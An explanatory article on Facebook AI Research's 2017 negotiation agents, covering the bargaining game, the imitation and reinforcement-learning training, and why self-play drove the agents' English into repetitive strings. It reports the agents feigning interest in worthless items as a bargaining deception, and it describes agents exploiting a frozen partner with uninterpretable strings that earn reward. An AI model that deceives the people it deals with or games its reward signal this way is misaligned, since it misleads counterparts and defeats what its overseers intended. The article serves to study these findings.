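# Facebook's 2017 negotiation agents: how they were trained, why their English broke down, and whether they learned to deceive

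## The bargaining game and the human dialogues behind it

In June 2017 Facebook AI Research (FAIR), a laboratory of the company now named Meta, published *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), a study of small neural networks that bargained in written English over books, hats and balls. These networks, called agents, first learned to imitate human bargainers and then practised bargaining to score points. The work became famous because some training runs drifted away from English into repetitive strings of words, and because Lewis and colleagues wrote that their agents had learned to deceive by feigning interest in items worth nothing to them.

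Recent papers still cite it, including *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) and *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), which studies how honest today's language models are when they haggle. Others have reused the game itself. *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Liao, Tomlin and Klein, 2024) changed the scoring so that the same task could be fully cooperative, strictly competitive or anything in between.

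### Why negotiation

When Facebook announced the work in 2017, it said chatbots could hold short conversations and do simple jobs such as booking a restaurant. In a booking, the customer and the program want the same thing, and neither has a reason to hide anything. In a board game like Go, one player's win is the other's loss. Negotiation falls between the two. Both parties do better with a deal than without one, but each would like the larger share, so each has some reason both to reveal what it wants and to keep it quiet.

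That mixture makes the language harder to interpret. Gratch, DeVault and colleagues (2015) pointed out in *Negotiation as a Challenge Problem for Virtual Humans* that negotiators hedge, obscure or lie about their preferences, so a listener has to attend to what the other side leaves out as well as what it says. Lewis added in the talk slides *Deal of No Deal?* [sic] that the task can never be "solved" because it is adversarial, since a tactic that works on one opponent may fail on another. Lewis also suggested a practical use for a negotiating bot: many people find negotiating awkward and might like to rehearse with one.

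Negotiation also appealed to researchers because its results could be measured. They had no good way to grade open-ended chat, since a remark can have many reasonable replies, but a negotiation over items with fixed values gives each side a numerical score.

### From dialogue acts to raw text

Most negotiation programs before this study avoided free-form language. People negotiated with them through menus, or the programs negotiated only with one another. The systems that accepted typed English usually translated it first into a small set of symbols that engineers had defined by hand.

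Rosenfeld, Zuckerman and colleagues (2014) built NegoChat, a program that played a job candidate negotiating salary, hours and other terms with a human employer. A classifier assigned each incoming sentence to one or more of 58 "dialogue acts", labels for what a sentence does. "I accept your salary offer, but only if you work for 10 hours" became two acts, an acceptance on salary and an offer of ten hours. A separate strategy module chose the next act, and a third component put it into English. This design is easy to inspect, but it depends on the classifier reading sentences correctly. After training on 775 labelled sentences, the classifier got 72% of sentences exactly right in the developers' tests, but only 54% in games with people. Some of what people typed, such as "What is your work experience?", fit none of the labels. When an expert corrected the translations by hand during play,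 an older negotiating program in the same system got better scores in less time, which suggests that much of the trouble came from misread sentences rather than poor bargaining.

FAIR took its task from a group at the University of Southern California that had run into the same problem with speech. DeVault, Mell and Gratch (2015), in *Toward Natural Turn-Taking in a Virtual Human Negotiation Agent*, had people bargain aloud with an animated character over a painting, two lamps and three crates of records. Two human operators ran the character from another room. One of them chose its lines from 11,487 prepared sentences, using a scheme that coded each sentence by up to eight features. Most of the sentences were there only to cover the many ways to divide the six objects.

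Other groups studied negotiation strategy without natural language. Cuayáhuitl, Keizer and Lemon (2015), in *Strategic Dialogue Management via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program to trade in the board game Settlers of Catan using only 70 coded offers, such as "S4C" for "I will give you sheep for clay", and three replies. It won 53% of its games against three rule-based opponents, where four equal players would each win 25%. A version that imitated human trades won 27%. Keizer, Guhe and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating Persuasion Strategies and Deep Reinforcement Learning methods for Negotiation Dialogue agents*, then tested that trading strategy against experienced human players, who won only 18.2% of the games, though there were just 11. The paper also cites work by Efstathiou and Lemon from 2014 and 2015 in which dialogue agents learned to bluff and lie, so FAIR was not the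 first to report machine bluffing in trading dialogues.

Lewis and colleagues dropped the symbols. Their network took in words and produced words, and it learned only from the text of human negotiations and the deals people reached. Researchers call such a system "end-to-end" because one trained model handles every step from the incoming message to the reply. The main advantage is that nobody has to invent a set of labels or pay annotators to apply them, and the same method can be used for other tasks. The drawback is that strategy and wording are no longer separate parts, so an engineer cannot read the current offer directly from the network, and training meant to improve the bargaining can also change the English.

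The agents are built around a language model, a program that learns from example text to predict the next word and can then write by choosing likely words one after another. A language model trained on negotiations will produce what a typical bargainer might type, but that training doesn't take into account whether the resulting deal was good. To train the agents to get better deals, FAIR used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat the choices that came before high rewards. The reward was the number of points an agent collected from the final deal. Reinforcement learning needs far more practice than people would sit through, so the agents practised by self-play, negotiating with a copy or close relative of the same model. They needed some English before they could do this, so FAIR first needed a game and a large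 number of people to play it.

### The rules

The game is what negotiation researchers call multi-issue bargaining, in which two parties must settle several matters at once that each values differently. Gratch and colleagues described it as a standard tool in teaching and research because a few numbers are enough to set up very different situations.

In FAIR's version both players see the same pool of five to seven items, made up of books, hats and balls. They have to divide it completely, with each item going to one player or the other. Each player also has a private list of values, the value function, giving the points that one book, one hat and one ball are worth to that player. Neither sees the other's list. A random procedure generates the values under three constraints:

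- For each player, the whole pool adds up to exactly 10 points.
- Every item is worth something to at least one player.
- Some items are worth something to both.

The last constraint creates the conflict. Without it, one player might value only the hats and the other only the books and balls, and both could score 10. When both value the same item, at least one of them must score below the maximum. The second constraint rules out items that neither player values, but an item can still be worthless to one of them. Gratch and colleagues had already noted, in their own version of the task, that a player who does not care about the painting can pretend to, and then trade this "invented" value for something else. FAIR's agents later appeared to do the same with books and balls.

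The two players take turns typing whatever they like. When one of them marks that they have reached an agreement, the conversation stops and each player separately enters the division as they understood it. If the entries match, each player scores the value of what they received. If the entries conflict, both score zero. After ten turns, the players may end the game without a deal, in which case both also score zero.

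Players in FAIR's game scored zero if they failed to agree. This was harsher than the task of DeVault and colleagues, in which a pair who ran out of time still got a small consolation equal to one of their most preferred items. In FAIR's game, a player who cared only about points would accept a single point over no deal, but people often did not behave that way.

### One scenario in numbers

Lewis and colleagues illustrate the data with a pool of three books, two hats and one ball. The first player values each book at 1 point, each hat at 3 and the ball at 1, so the whole pool is worth 3 + 6 + 1 = 10 points. The second player values each book at 2, each hat at 1 and the ball at 2, for a total of 6 + 2 + 2 = 10.

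The first player opened by asking for all the books and hats, leaving the ball for the second. The second player asked for a book as well, and the first agreed. The table compares the opening proposal and the final deal with two other splits the pair could have chosen.

| Split | First player | Second player | Pareto optimal? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opening proposal | 3 books, 2 hats: 3 + 6 = 9 | 1 ball: 2 | Yes |
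| Deal the pair made | 2 books, 2 hats: 2 + 6 = 8 | 1 book, 1 ball: 2 + 2 = 4 | Yes |
| Three items each | 2 books, 1 hat: 2 + 3 = 5 | 1 book, 1 hat, 1 ball: 2 + 1 + 2 = 5 | No |
| Hats to one, the rest to the other | 2 hats: 6 | 3 books, 1 ball: 6 + 2 = 8 | Yes |

A deal is Pareto optimal when neither player can gain unless the other loses. The split with three items each is not Pareto optimal, although it looks like a fair compromise. If the first player trades two books for the second player's hat, the first goes from 5 points to 6 and the second from 5 to 8, because each had been holding items the other valued more. The resulting split, in the last row, has the highest possible combined score, 14 points.

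The deal the two people made, 8 points to 4, is also Pareto optimal, because the second player could gain only at the first player's expense. The measure detects waste but doesn't measure fairness, so even giving everything to one player, 10 points to 0, is Pareto optimal here. Of the 24 possible ways to divide this pool, 10 are Pareto optimal. The players cannot check this themselves, because each sees only their own point values and has to infer the other's from the conversation.

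### The human dialogues

FAIR collected its examples on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Only workers in the United States with a 95% approval rating and at least 5,000 earlier tasks could take part. FAIR told them to "Try hard to get as many points as you can!" and paid $0.15 per dialogue, with a $0.05 bonus for a maximal score. The pay was low, and workers who could not reach the maximum had little financial reason to seek more points. A later project, *CaSiNo* (Chawla, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021), paid $2 for about twenty minutes, plus 8.33 cents for every point.

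The result was 5,808 dialogues based on 2,236 scenarios, so different pairs often played the same scenario. Each scenario specified a pool of items and their value to each player. The dialogues averaged 6.6 turns, with 7.6 words per turn.

These conversations also give the human baseline for the agents. Pairs reached a matching agreement in 80.1% of dialogues. In the rest, both players got nothing, either because they gave up or because their final entries did not match. The average score was 6.0 out of 10, and 76.9% of deals were Pareto optimal, meaning that neither player could have scored more without the other scoring less. If the average counts failed negotiations as zero, as the agents' main scores do, people who reached a deal scored about 7.5 points each, which is possible because the two players usually want somewhat different things.

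Some of the exchanges are heated. One that Lewis showed in the talk includes a "final offer", a complaint about unfairness and a threat to walk away. Another appears on Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Deal or No Deal Negotiator*, which describes the public release. In it, the three books were worth nothing to the first player, the hat was worth 8 and each of the two balls was worth 1. That player opened with "i love basketball and reading". The partner, who valued every item, first asked for the hat and the balls, but eventually took all the books and balls for 7 points and left the first player the hat, for 8. The opening message may have been a bluff or only a joke about the items, but in it a person expressed a liking for worthless books before any agent did.

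Most of the language is plainer than that. He, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, compared FAIR's collection with two others. It was over five times as large as a set of 1,081 Settlers of Catan dialogues but had a smaller vocabulary, 2,719 words against 4,921. Their own collection, in which people haggled over second-hand goods from Craigslist, had a vocabulary of 13,928 words, and its turns were twice as long. Chawla and colleagues attributed the plain language to the items. Players have no reason to want a hat except its point value, so they rarely explain or persuade, and most dialogues are little more than an exchange of offers. This partly helped FAIR, since a small network can learn a small vocabulary from a few thousand conversations, but it also meant that an agent could sound fluent in this game with a very narrow command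 of English.

Before any training, Lewis and colleagues set aside 252 scenarios, with their 526 dialogues, as a test set. Holding back whole scenarios meant that the agents were tested on combinations of items and values that were not in the training data. Holding back individual dialogues could have left the same combinations in both sets, because several pairs of people might have played the same scenario.

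## Imitating people, then practising for reward

FAIR trained the agents in two stages. First, a network learned to predict what human bargainers typed and which deals they entered. Lewis and colleagues call this imitation model LIKELIHOOD, because training maximised the likelihood it assigned to the human text. Then a copy of the model practised bargaining for points.

### One dialogue, two examples

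Because the two players saw different values, Lewis and colleagues turned every dialogue into two training examples, one from each person's side.

Each training example starts with one player's goals, written as six integers that give, for each type of item, the number in the pool and the value of one. In the negotiation over three books, two hats and one ball that ended 8 points to 4, the first player's goals are 3, 1, 2, 3, 1, 1, meaning three books worth 1 point each, two hats worth 3 each and one ball worth 1. The second player's are 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 2. The whole conversation follows as one string, with a marker before each message showing whether this player wrote it or read it. The conversation is the same in both players' examples except that these markers are swapped. A last marker shows where one player declared a deal. The example ends with the deal itself, six more integers giving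 the number of books, hats and balls that each side receives.

After FAIR set aside the test dialogues, 5,282 conversations remained. At two examples per conversation, that left at most 10,564 for training, because FAIR also needed some for tuning. The network learned English only from these examples, as its word representations had no earlier training on other text. FAIR replaced any word that occurred fewer than 20 times with a generic "unknown" symbol.

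### Predicting each word

The full system contains four gated recurrent units (GRUs), a type of recurrent neural network. A recurrent network processes a sequence one step at a time and carries forward a list of numbers, the hidden state, which summarises the sequence so far. In a GRU, learned "gates" control how much of the old summary is kept at each step and how much new information replaces it, which helps the network retain information from many words earlier.

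One GRU encodes the six goal numbers as a list of 64 numbers. Another, with a hidden state of 128 numbers, processes the conversation. At each word, it combines its previous hidden state, the previous word and the encoded goals into a new hidden state. It uses this state to score every word in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. According to Lewis and colleagues, including the goals at every word helps the network learn how language depends on them.

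To write a message, the program draws a word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the conversation and repeats until it draws the marker that ends the turn. FAIR doubled all the scores before the softmax to favour more likely words. This squares the ratio between any two probabilities, so a word that was twice as likely as another becomes four times as likely.

The partner's messages pass through the same GRU and the same parameters, the adjustable numbers that training changes. In the imitation stage, the network learns to predict those messages too, but the goals it receives contain only its own side's values. It can learn that people on its own side tend to ask for hats when hats are worth a lot to them. To predict the partner's words, it has only the conversation and what can be inferred from the rules. For example, a ball that is worth nothing to its own side must be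 worth something to the partner.

In a live negotiation, the network processes the partner's words as they arrive, so it doesn't need to predict them. But it can predict them, and FAIR later used this ability to let the agent simulate the rest of a conversation before choosing a message.

### Working out the deal

When a conversation ends, the agent has to enter a division of the items, as the human players did. A separate classifier chooses this division. It uses the remaining two GRUs, which read the dialogue in opposite directions, so that the representation of each word reflects the words before and after it. An attention mechanism then summarises the conversation as a weighted average of these representations. Dialogues often end with something like "Ok, deal", which doesn't specify the split. The terms usually appear a message or two earlier, and attention lets the classifier use them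 directly.

The classifier combines that summary with the encoded goals and produces probabilities for each of the six numbers in the deal. It predicts each number independently, so the most likely values can contradict one another, such as two books for each player when the pool has only three. To prevent this, the program goes through every legal split, multiplies the probabilities of its six numbers and picks the split with the highest product. The example above has only 24 legal splits, so checking them all is quick.

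### The two-part loss

Imitation training adjusts the parameters to reduce a number called the loss, which measures how badly the network predicted the human examples. Written out in words, the loss is:

loss = − Σ log p(word, given the earlier words and the goals) − 0.5 × Σ log p(deal number, given the whole dialogue and the goals)

The first sum runs over every word of the conversation and the second over the six numbers of the deal. Because of the logarithm, confident mistakes add much more to the loss. A word that the person typed adds 0.69 if the network gave it a probability of 0.5, but 4.6 if the network gave it a probability of 0.01.

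The first part trains the network to write like the people in the data. The second, which has half the weight, trains it to recognise what deal a conversation reached. FAIR chose that weight by testing on development data. When the two people in a conversation had entered conflicting deals, FAIR left the deal out of training because there was no agreed answer to learn.

This loss doesn't take into account the points a negotiator scores, although the model receives the value of each item as input. So a dialogue in which someone gave away all their best items counts as much as one in which they bargained well.

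FAIR ran 30 passes through the data and kept the version with the lowest perplexity on validation dialogues. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts human text. FAIR then continued training that version with smaller and smaller adjustments.

### A negotiator that agrees too easily

The resulting model wrote fluent English but bargained poorly. In one example from Lewis's talk slides, it answers "Great, thanks!" to the offer "You can have one hat". When the other side says "I'll take everything", it answers "Sounds good to me!" on one slide and "That works!" on another. In this game, accepting that demand means scoring zero, the same as reaching no deal.

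A few examples from a talk can't show how often this happened, but the paper also describes the imitation models as "overly willing to compromise". The slides attribute this to the model having no knowledge of the task and merely imitating people. That is a little too strong, because the model receives the item values as input and can learn how people with given values tend to talk. But nothing in its training favours good deals over bad ones, except that people accepted bad offers less often.

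Lewis and colleagues give another reason, which is that there are only a few ways to accept an offer and a great many ways to make a new one. Each particular counteroffer therefore gets a small share of the probability, while "deal" gets a large one. This alone needn't make the model accept too often. If people countered 70% of the time, random draws from an accurate model would also counter 70% of the time, in various wordings. But FAIR doubled the scores, which makes the most likely word even more likely. Suppose "deal" has a 30% chance of being the first word of a reply, and counteroffers begin with seven other words at 10% each. After the doubling, "deal" has a 56% chance. The doubling kept the English tidy, but it probably also made the model accept more often.

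When the imitation model negotiated with itself, 76% of its messages also appeared word for word in the training data. Lewis and colleagues checked the rest by hand and found that the overwhelming majority were fluent English, at least when read in isolation.

### Practising for points

To get a better bargainer, FAIR started from the imitation model and trained it further with REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method that Ronald Williams published in 1992. REINFORCE makes a model's choices more or less likely, and here each choice was a single word.

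The agent receives its goals and starts a conversation with a partner, which is another copy of the imitation model with goals of its own. The two negotiate to the end, and the agent collects its score. Only then does any learning take place. Every word that the agent wrote receives a credit:

credit = 0.95^(T − t) × (r − μ)

In this formula r is the agent's score, μ is the running average of its scores in earlier conversations, T is the length of the dialogue and t is the word's position in it. (The published equation also has a summation sign over the agent's words. Taken literally, it would give every word the same total and cancel the effect of position. The version here matches the paper's description of the discount, which says that it rewards actions near the end more strongly.)

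Subtracting the average matters because scores in this game are never negative. Otherwise, even a conversation that earned a single point would make all of its words more probable, though by less than a good one would. The subtraction makes the credit positive when the agent did better than usual and negative when it did worse. Lewis and colleagues give the standard technical reason, that subtracting the average can reduce the variance of the updates, which is how much they vary by luck from one conversation to the next.

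The factor of 0.95 reduces the credit for words further from the end of the dialogue. The last word receives full credit, the word before it 95% as much, and so on back to the beginning.

For each word, REINFORCE then moves the parameters in the direction that raises the logarithm of the word's probability, scaled by the word's credit. A positive credit makes the word more probable in that context, and a negative one makes it less probable. The partner's words receive no credit, since the agent didn't choose them.

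### An illustrative calculation

Suppose the agent's running average is 5 points. The table below uses invented numbers to show the credit given to words at various distances from the end of three conversations.

| Steps from the end | Discount | Agent scores 8 | Agent scores 2 | No deal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | +3.0 | −3.0 | −5.0 |
| 10 | 0.60 | +1.8 | −1.8 | −3.0 |
| 20 | 0.36 | +1.1 | −1.1 | −1.8 |
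| 50 | 0.08 | +0.2 | −0.2 | −0.4 |

Ten steps before the end of the conversation that earned 8 points, the partner has just made an offer. In this simplified example, the agent can begin its reply with only two words: "deal", with a probability of 80%, or "no", with 20%. It draws "no". The credit for that word is +1.8, and FAIR's learning rate, which scales each adjustment, was 0.1. If only these two words' scores could change, one update would raise the probability of "no" from 20% to 25%. If "no" had led to a score of 2, its probability would have fallen to about 16%.

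In a real update, making "no" more likely here also changes what the agent writes elsewhere, because the network uses the same parameters in every context. One conversation is also weak evidence that refusing helped. The agent may have scored 8 because it refused that offer, or because the partner would have conceded anyway. The method relies on many conversations to average out such coincidences.

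The discount is steep because it applies per word rather than per message. A typical human dialogue ran to about 50 words, and in a conversation of that length the first word receives only about 8% of the credit that the last one does. This weighting is reasonable for an acceptance, which settles the score directly, but less so for an opening demand, which can shape everything that follows.

### The frozen partner and the return to human text

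FAIR took two precautions to keep the agent's language close to human English. The first was to let only one of the two networks learn from the conversations, while the other stayed as it was after imitation training. Lewis and colleagues did this because updating both had led their language away from English. "Self-play" is therefore a slightly loose name, since the agent always negotiated against its starting version rather than its current one.

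A frozen partner keeps responding to words much as the people in the data did. To get two hats, the agent has to use words that a model of human bargainers will treat as a request for two hats, because conflicting final entries score zero. But the partner also keeps its faults. It was liable to accept "I'll take everything", so demanding more was likely to score better in training than it would against people. Lewis's slides describe the trained agent as a "much more aggressive negotiator" and warn that this training was sensitive to its settings.

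The second precaution was to keep training on the human dialogues. After every four reinforcement learning updates, FAIR made one imitation update on a batch of 16 human examples, at five times the learning rate. Both kinds of update change the same parameters, often in different directions, because reinforcement learning favours whatever scored well against the partner, while imitation favours whatever people typed, including their readiness to agree.

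The whole second stage used 4,086 simulated conversations, fewer than the 5,808 that FAIR had bought from people. The human conversations could not have replaced the simulated ones, because REINFORCE requires the results of the agent's own messages, which change as it learns. If there was one reinforcement learning update per conversation, as the paper's description implies, the stage also included about 1,020 imitation updates. These covered some 16,300 examples, or roughly one and a half passes through the human data, compared with 30 passes in the first stage before its final adjustments.

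### One score for every word

In their announcement of the work, Lewis and colleagues said that imitation taught the network how language maps onto meaning, while reinforcement learning helped it decide which message to send. The REINFORCE update does not enforce this intended division, because it applies the reward to every word the agent wrote.

In the message "I need the hats and you can have the rest", the word "hats" largely decides how many points the agent will get. Whether it writes "need" or "want" probably matters much less, and the small words that make the sentence grammatical hardly affect the score. But all the words in a dialogue receive credit of the same sign, and the credit for neighbouring words differs by only 5%. If the conversation goes well, the update raises the probability of asking for hats, along with that of any odd phrasing or grammatical slip in the same message.

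Researchers call this the credit assignment problem, and they are still working on it for much larger language models. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveyed 56 methods for dealing with it that had appeared since January 2024. Both REINFORCE and GRPO, a newer method that developers have used to train reasoning models, normally give every word of an answer the same credit. Zhang calls this "a crude approximation" but says it works when the sequences are short. A typical FAIR negotiation over books and hats ran to about 50 words, whereas Zhang puts a hard mathematics answer at 10,000 to 30,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) or more. The crude method therefore had a fair chance of improving the agents' bargaining, but it gave less assurance about their wording, which the score barely measured.

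Recent experiments suggest that spreading credit evenly can make training less effective. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) compares two ways of training a model on several rewards at once. Both compute the same credit for each reward, but one spreads it over the whole answer while the other directs it to the words that the reward concerns. The targeted version had the best average results on all three tasks and with all six models tested. FAIR used only one reward, so the comparison applies only in part, but its training had a similar problem because words received credit for results that they did little to bring about.

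Manvi, Hong and Frans (2026), in *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning*, address the problem by training a model to estimate, at each word, how well the attempt is likely to end. Each word is given credit according to how much it changes that estimate. The model also receives privileged information that makes estimating easier. In their tests, the method assigned credit more accurately and led to faster improvement. In a negotiation, the estimate might jump when the agent asks for two hats instead of one and stay flat through the rest of the sentence. FAIR's training used only the final score and the running average.

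Even with better credit assignment, the end-to-end design would still have had a drawback, because the same parameters controlled both strategy and wording. In *Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue*, Yarats and Lewis (2017) later redesigned the model so that the reward affected only the part that chooses what a message should convey.

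## Why practice pulled the agents away from English

In the paper, Lewis and colleagues explain the frozen partner in a single sentence, reporting that "updating the parameters of both agents led to divergence from human language". They print no example of this divergence. In their announcement, they went further and wrote that the language diverged "as the agents developed their own language for negotiating". That further claim needs its own evidence, because an agent can stop writing English without developing another language.

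### The strings and the run that produced them

The best-known example comes from the slides of a talk by Lewis. One agent writes "i can i i everything else", followed by a row of full stops. The other answers "balls have zero to me to me to me" and goes on repeating the last two words. A later message reads "i i can i i i everything else", and the reply is "balls have a ball to me to me", again with many repeats.

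Nextgov's *What an AI's Non-Human Language Actually Looks Like*, a reprint of Adrienne LaFrance's June 2017 article for The Atlantic, gives a longer transcript, with six messages from each side. In it, an agent named Bob writes the lines about "everything else" and one named Alice writes the lines about balls.

Neither version identifies the training run that produced the exchange, but the order of Lewis's slides is a good indication. The strings come right after a slide on plain self-play with REINFORCE and before the slide that introduces the frozen partner and the continued training on human text. So the run probably had neither safeguard, and both networks were probably learning. The English broke down on both sides, which fits this but is weaker evidence, because a frozen network might also answer strange text with strange text. Either way, Alice and Bob were probably not the agents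 that later bargained with people.

Lewis's slides also show agents bargaining badly in good English. In one exchange, two agents argue over who should settle for two hats. One makes a "final offer", and the exchange ends with a demand for all three hats and no deal. A FAIR spokesperson similarly told LaFrance that after some adjustments, the agents' conversations stayed readable but their bargaining was bad. Lewis's warning that reinforcement learning was sensitive to its settings applies to both the broken English and the bad bargaining.

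### Why the reward did nothing for English

Dhruv Batra, who co-wrote the paper, explained to Fast Company's design site, Co.Design, in July 2017 that "there was no reward to sticking to English language." Slashdot's *Facebook's AI Keeps Inventing Languages That Humans Can't Understand* (2017) reproduces the remark.

The scoring rules support what he said. An agent's messages can change its score in only three ways: by influencing the partner's replies, by changing when the conversation ends, and by changing which divisions the two deal classifiers choose. Bad grammar lowers the score only if it affects one of these.

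The classifiers do little to prevent nonsense. A classifier always chooses one of the legal splits, so even a row of full stops leads to some division of the books, hats and balls. Imitation training taught it to choose sensibly only for conversations like those in the human data, and its choices for other text are arbitrary. But if a string reliably leads both classifiers to the same split, and that split earns points for the agent that wrote the string, REINFORCE makes every word of the string more likely.

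The two classifiers might well classify text the same way even if no person could follow it, because both began as copies of one network and both process the same conversation.

The strings from Alice and Bob still contain "balls", "zero", "to me" and "everything else", the sort of words a classifier would have used to identify who was getting what in human dialogues. The grammar that connected them is mostly gone. This is only a guess from a few lines of text, but one would expect this pattern if the reward preserved the words that affected the deal and did nothing to preserve the rest.

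Wording can also drift when the new version has no advantage. Suppose that "I want the hats" and "I I want the hats" earn the same number of points on average. REINFORCE then favours neither in the long run, but each update depends on one noisy conversation. If the agent happens to write the second version in a few lucky negotiations, it becomes more likely to write that version again. Later bad luck may or may not reverse the change. Only the updates on human text pull the agent back towards the wording that people use.

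### Two learners, or one learner and an unprepared partner

FAIR's remark about updating both agents suggests that the networks adapted to each other. When both networks learn, a phrase's effect on the partner can change. Suppose Alice writes "to me to me" in a conversation that happens to go well for it, and the update makes the phrase more likely. Bob's network is also learning from its own results in the same conversations, so it adapts its replies to a partner that writes "to me to me". That can make the phrase work better the next time, and Alice's next update then makes it even more likely. After many rounds, each network may be well adapted to the other's habits but poorly adapted to how people negotiate.

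Yarats and Lewis later described a problem that can arise even when only one agent is learning. In self-play, they wrote, a model can earn a high reward by finding "uninterpretable sequences of tokens" that were not in its partner's training data. FAIR's collection contains about 38,000 messages written by people, but a vocabulary of only 100 words allows 10^20 ten-word messages, so the partner's training covered almost none of them. Its responses to the rest are largely accidental, and some help the learner. The partner might reply "deal", or its classifier might give away the hats. The learner only has to write a string that triggers such a response by chance before a high score.

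Freezing the partner prevents the two agents from adapting to each other, but it also makes a weakness in the partner easier to exploit, because the weakness doesn't change. If a partner that was still learning lost points whenever it accepted a certain odd string, it would gradually accept that string less often. This is a good reason for FAIR's other safeguard, the continued training on human text.

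Yarats and Lewis found that using reinforcement learning to update every parameter of a model could produce high scores, but only with poor language. They used a redesigned network, so the result doesn't settle why Alice and Bob's English broke down. The 2017 paper's sentence about updating both agents suggests that they adapted to each other. Unfamiliar input could also have contributed, since early on each network would have had little training on the other's odd strings.

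The difference matters for the claim that the agents had their own language. Two networks that adapt to each other could settle on phrases that carry information, such as one for "I value the hats" and another for "I value the books". But a string that triggers a favourable response from a partner that hasn't adapted to it need not carry any information about what its sender values.

### The shorthand reading

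Batra suggested to Co.Design that the strings might be a kind of shorthand. If one agent says "the" five times, he said, "you interpret that to mean I want five copies of this item". Big Think quotes this remark and his comparison to the shorthands that human communities create. The Mary Sue's *Artificial Intelligence Invents New Language Humans Can’t Understand* quotes a bolder version, in which a single special token could stand for "a very complicated thought".

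Batra's "the" was a made-up example, and neither agent writes "the" five times in the transcript. But Comic Sands printed his remark just after lines from Alice and Bob, so it is easy to mistake for a translation of them. Nine years later, *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026) presented a translation as fact, giving one of Bob's lines the meaning "I'll have three, and you have everything else."

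Alice's side of the transcript fits this idea poorly. In four messages in LaFrance's version, Alice writes that balls have "zero" or "0", then repeats "to me" eight times and adds a stray "to". In the two messages with "a ball", "to me" appears seven times. No pool in this game has more than seven items in total, so eight cannot be a number of balls. A code that used eight repeats for "zero" and seven for "a ball" would also be strange.

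A length limit is a simpler explanation for some of the repeats. All four "zero" messages are 20 words long and stop in the middle of a phrase, as they would if the network had started repeating itself and the program had cut it off. The exact number of repeats may not mean much, because the published copies differ. Alice's opening message has nine repeats in Lewis's slides and eight in LaFrance's copy, and a later message has five in Lewis's slides and seven in LaFrance's.

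Bob's lines are a better candidate. His six messages contain three, one, five, one, five and three "i"s, all possible numbers of items. Kahn's translation fits the line with three "i"s after "can". But Bob never names an item, and "I'll have three" doesn't settle a deal over books, hats and balls unless someone specifies three of what.

Alice's replies don't follow the number of times Bob says "i" either. Two of Bob's messages have a single "i", and Alice answers one with "a ball" and the other with "zero". She also gives one reply of each kind to his two messages with five. Six exchanges are too few to establish a code or to rule one out, especially one that depends on word order or earlier messages. Neither published copy includes the pool of items, the two lists of values or the final deal, so readers can't use them to check a translation.

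The strings were not efficient in length, although Kahn also writes that they conveyed meaning efficiently. Alice's messages run to 18 or 20 words, while the people in FAIR's data averaged 7.6 words per turn. The reward gave the agents no reason to be brief, since a deal was worth the same number of points regardless of message length. Wilson (2017), who wrote the Co.Design article, asked Facebook and various experts whether computers might run more efficiently by using such shorthand, but "couldn't get a firm answer".

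The best evidence for the shorthand reading comes from FAIR's spokesperson, who told LaFrance that conversations like this one sometimes still ended in successful negotiations. That is a little surprising, since LaFrance points out that Alice doesn't change its opening position. A deal required both agents to enter matching divisions, and in a pool with 24 possible splits, two independent random choices would match only about 4% of the time.

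But the agents' classifiers had a common origin and processed the same text, so the agents could agree without either having learned anything about the other's values. For example, if both tended to give the balls to Bob whenever the text was unfamiliar, they would often reach a "deal". FAIR's spokesperson said only "sometimes" and gave no success rate, so we can't tell whether the agents had a working code or just shared a habit.

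LaFrance asked Mark Liberman, a linguist at the University of Pennsylvania, whether this was language, and Liberman published his full answers in Language Log's *balls have zero to me to me to me to me* (2017). He thought it reasonable to call the agents' system a language in the loose sense in which people call the ones and zeros that control a processor "machine language". Asked whether it resembled a new human language, he answered "probably not", but added that there was too little information to tell. He saw no clear sign that the process produced the word, phrase and sentence structure of human languages. He expected the system to be short-lived and called it "a sort of PR stunt built on an experimental accident".

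Liberman also noticed that the strings looked like what Google Translate produced at the time when people typed nonsense into it. He had collected several examples that spring, and he said there were good reasons for the likeness. Google Translate produced such strings even though nobody rewarded it for inventing a code. Neural networks that write one word at a time can fall into loops when their input is unlike anything in their training, and that is enough to explain a loop of "to me to me".

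Batra has since put more weight on such explanations. He told Kahn that people like to see intention in things that have "perfectly reasonable mechanistic explanations", and he saw the same habit in the reaction to his 2017 study.

### What evidence of meaning would look like

Other researchers in the field of emergent communication have studied codes that arise between learning agents and found ways to test whether these codes carry information. *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017) appeared in the same month as FAIR's paper and also had Batra as an author. In this study, two agents played a cooperative guessing game with 64 objects, one for each combination of four colours, four shapes and four styles. One agent could see the object. The other knew which two properties it had to find out, such as colour and shape, and could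 ask about them by sending a symbol with no preset meaning. After two questions and two answers it guessed the properties, and both agents received the same reward.

In this game a high score is good evidence of communication, because the guesser cannot see the object and would get both properties right by luck only one time in 16. The agents reached 100% on the objects they had trained on, but their codes were nothing like a human language. When each agent had 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and labeled each whole object with a pair of symbols.

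Kottur and colleagues then tested the agents on objects they had never seen. With the large vocabulary, the agents got both properties right only 25.6% of the time, since they had no labels for new objects. With three symbols for questions and 12 for answers, they got both right 38.5% of the time. This rose to 74.4% only when the researchers cut the answers to four symbols and erased the answerer's memory after each round. The answerer then always used the same symbol for blue when asked about colour, and the agents could describe new objects by combining symbols they already used.

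So researchers can show that a code carries real information even when they can't read it at first glance. But these agents had a shared goal and could not succeed without communicating. FAIR's agents were bargaining, so their goals were partly opposed, and they could sometimes match their entries without telling each other anything.

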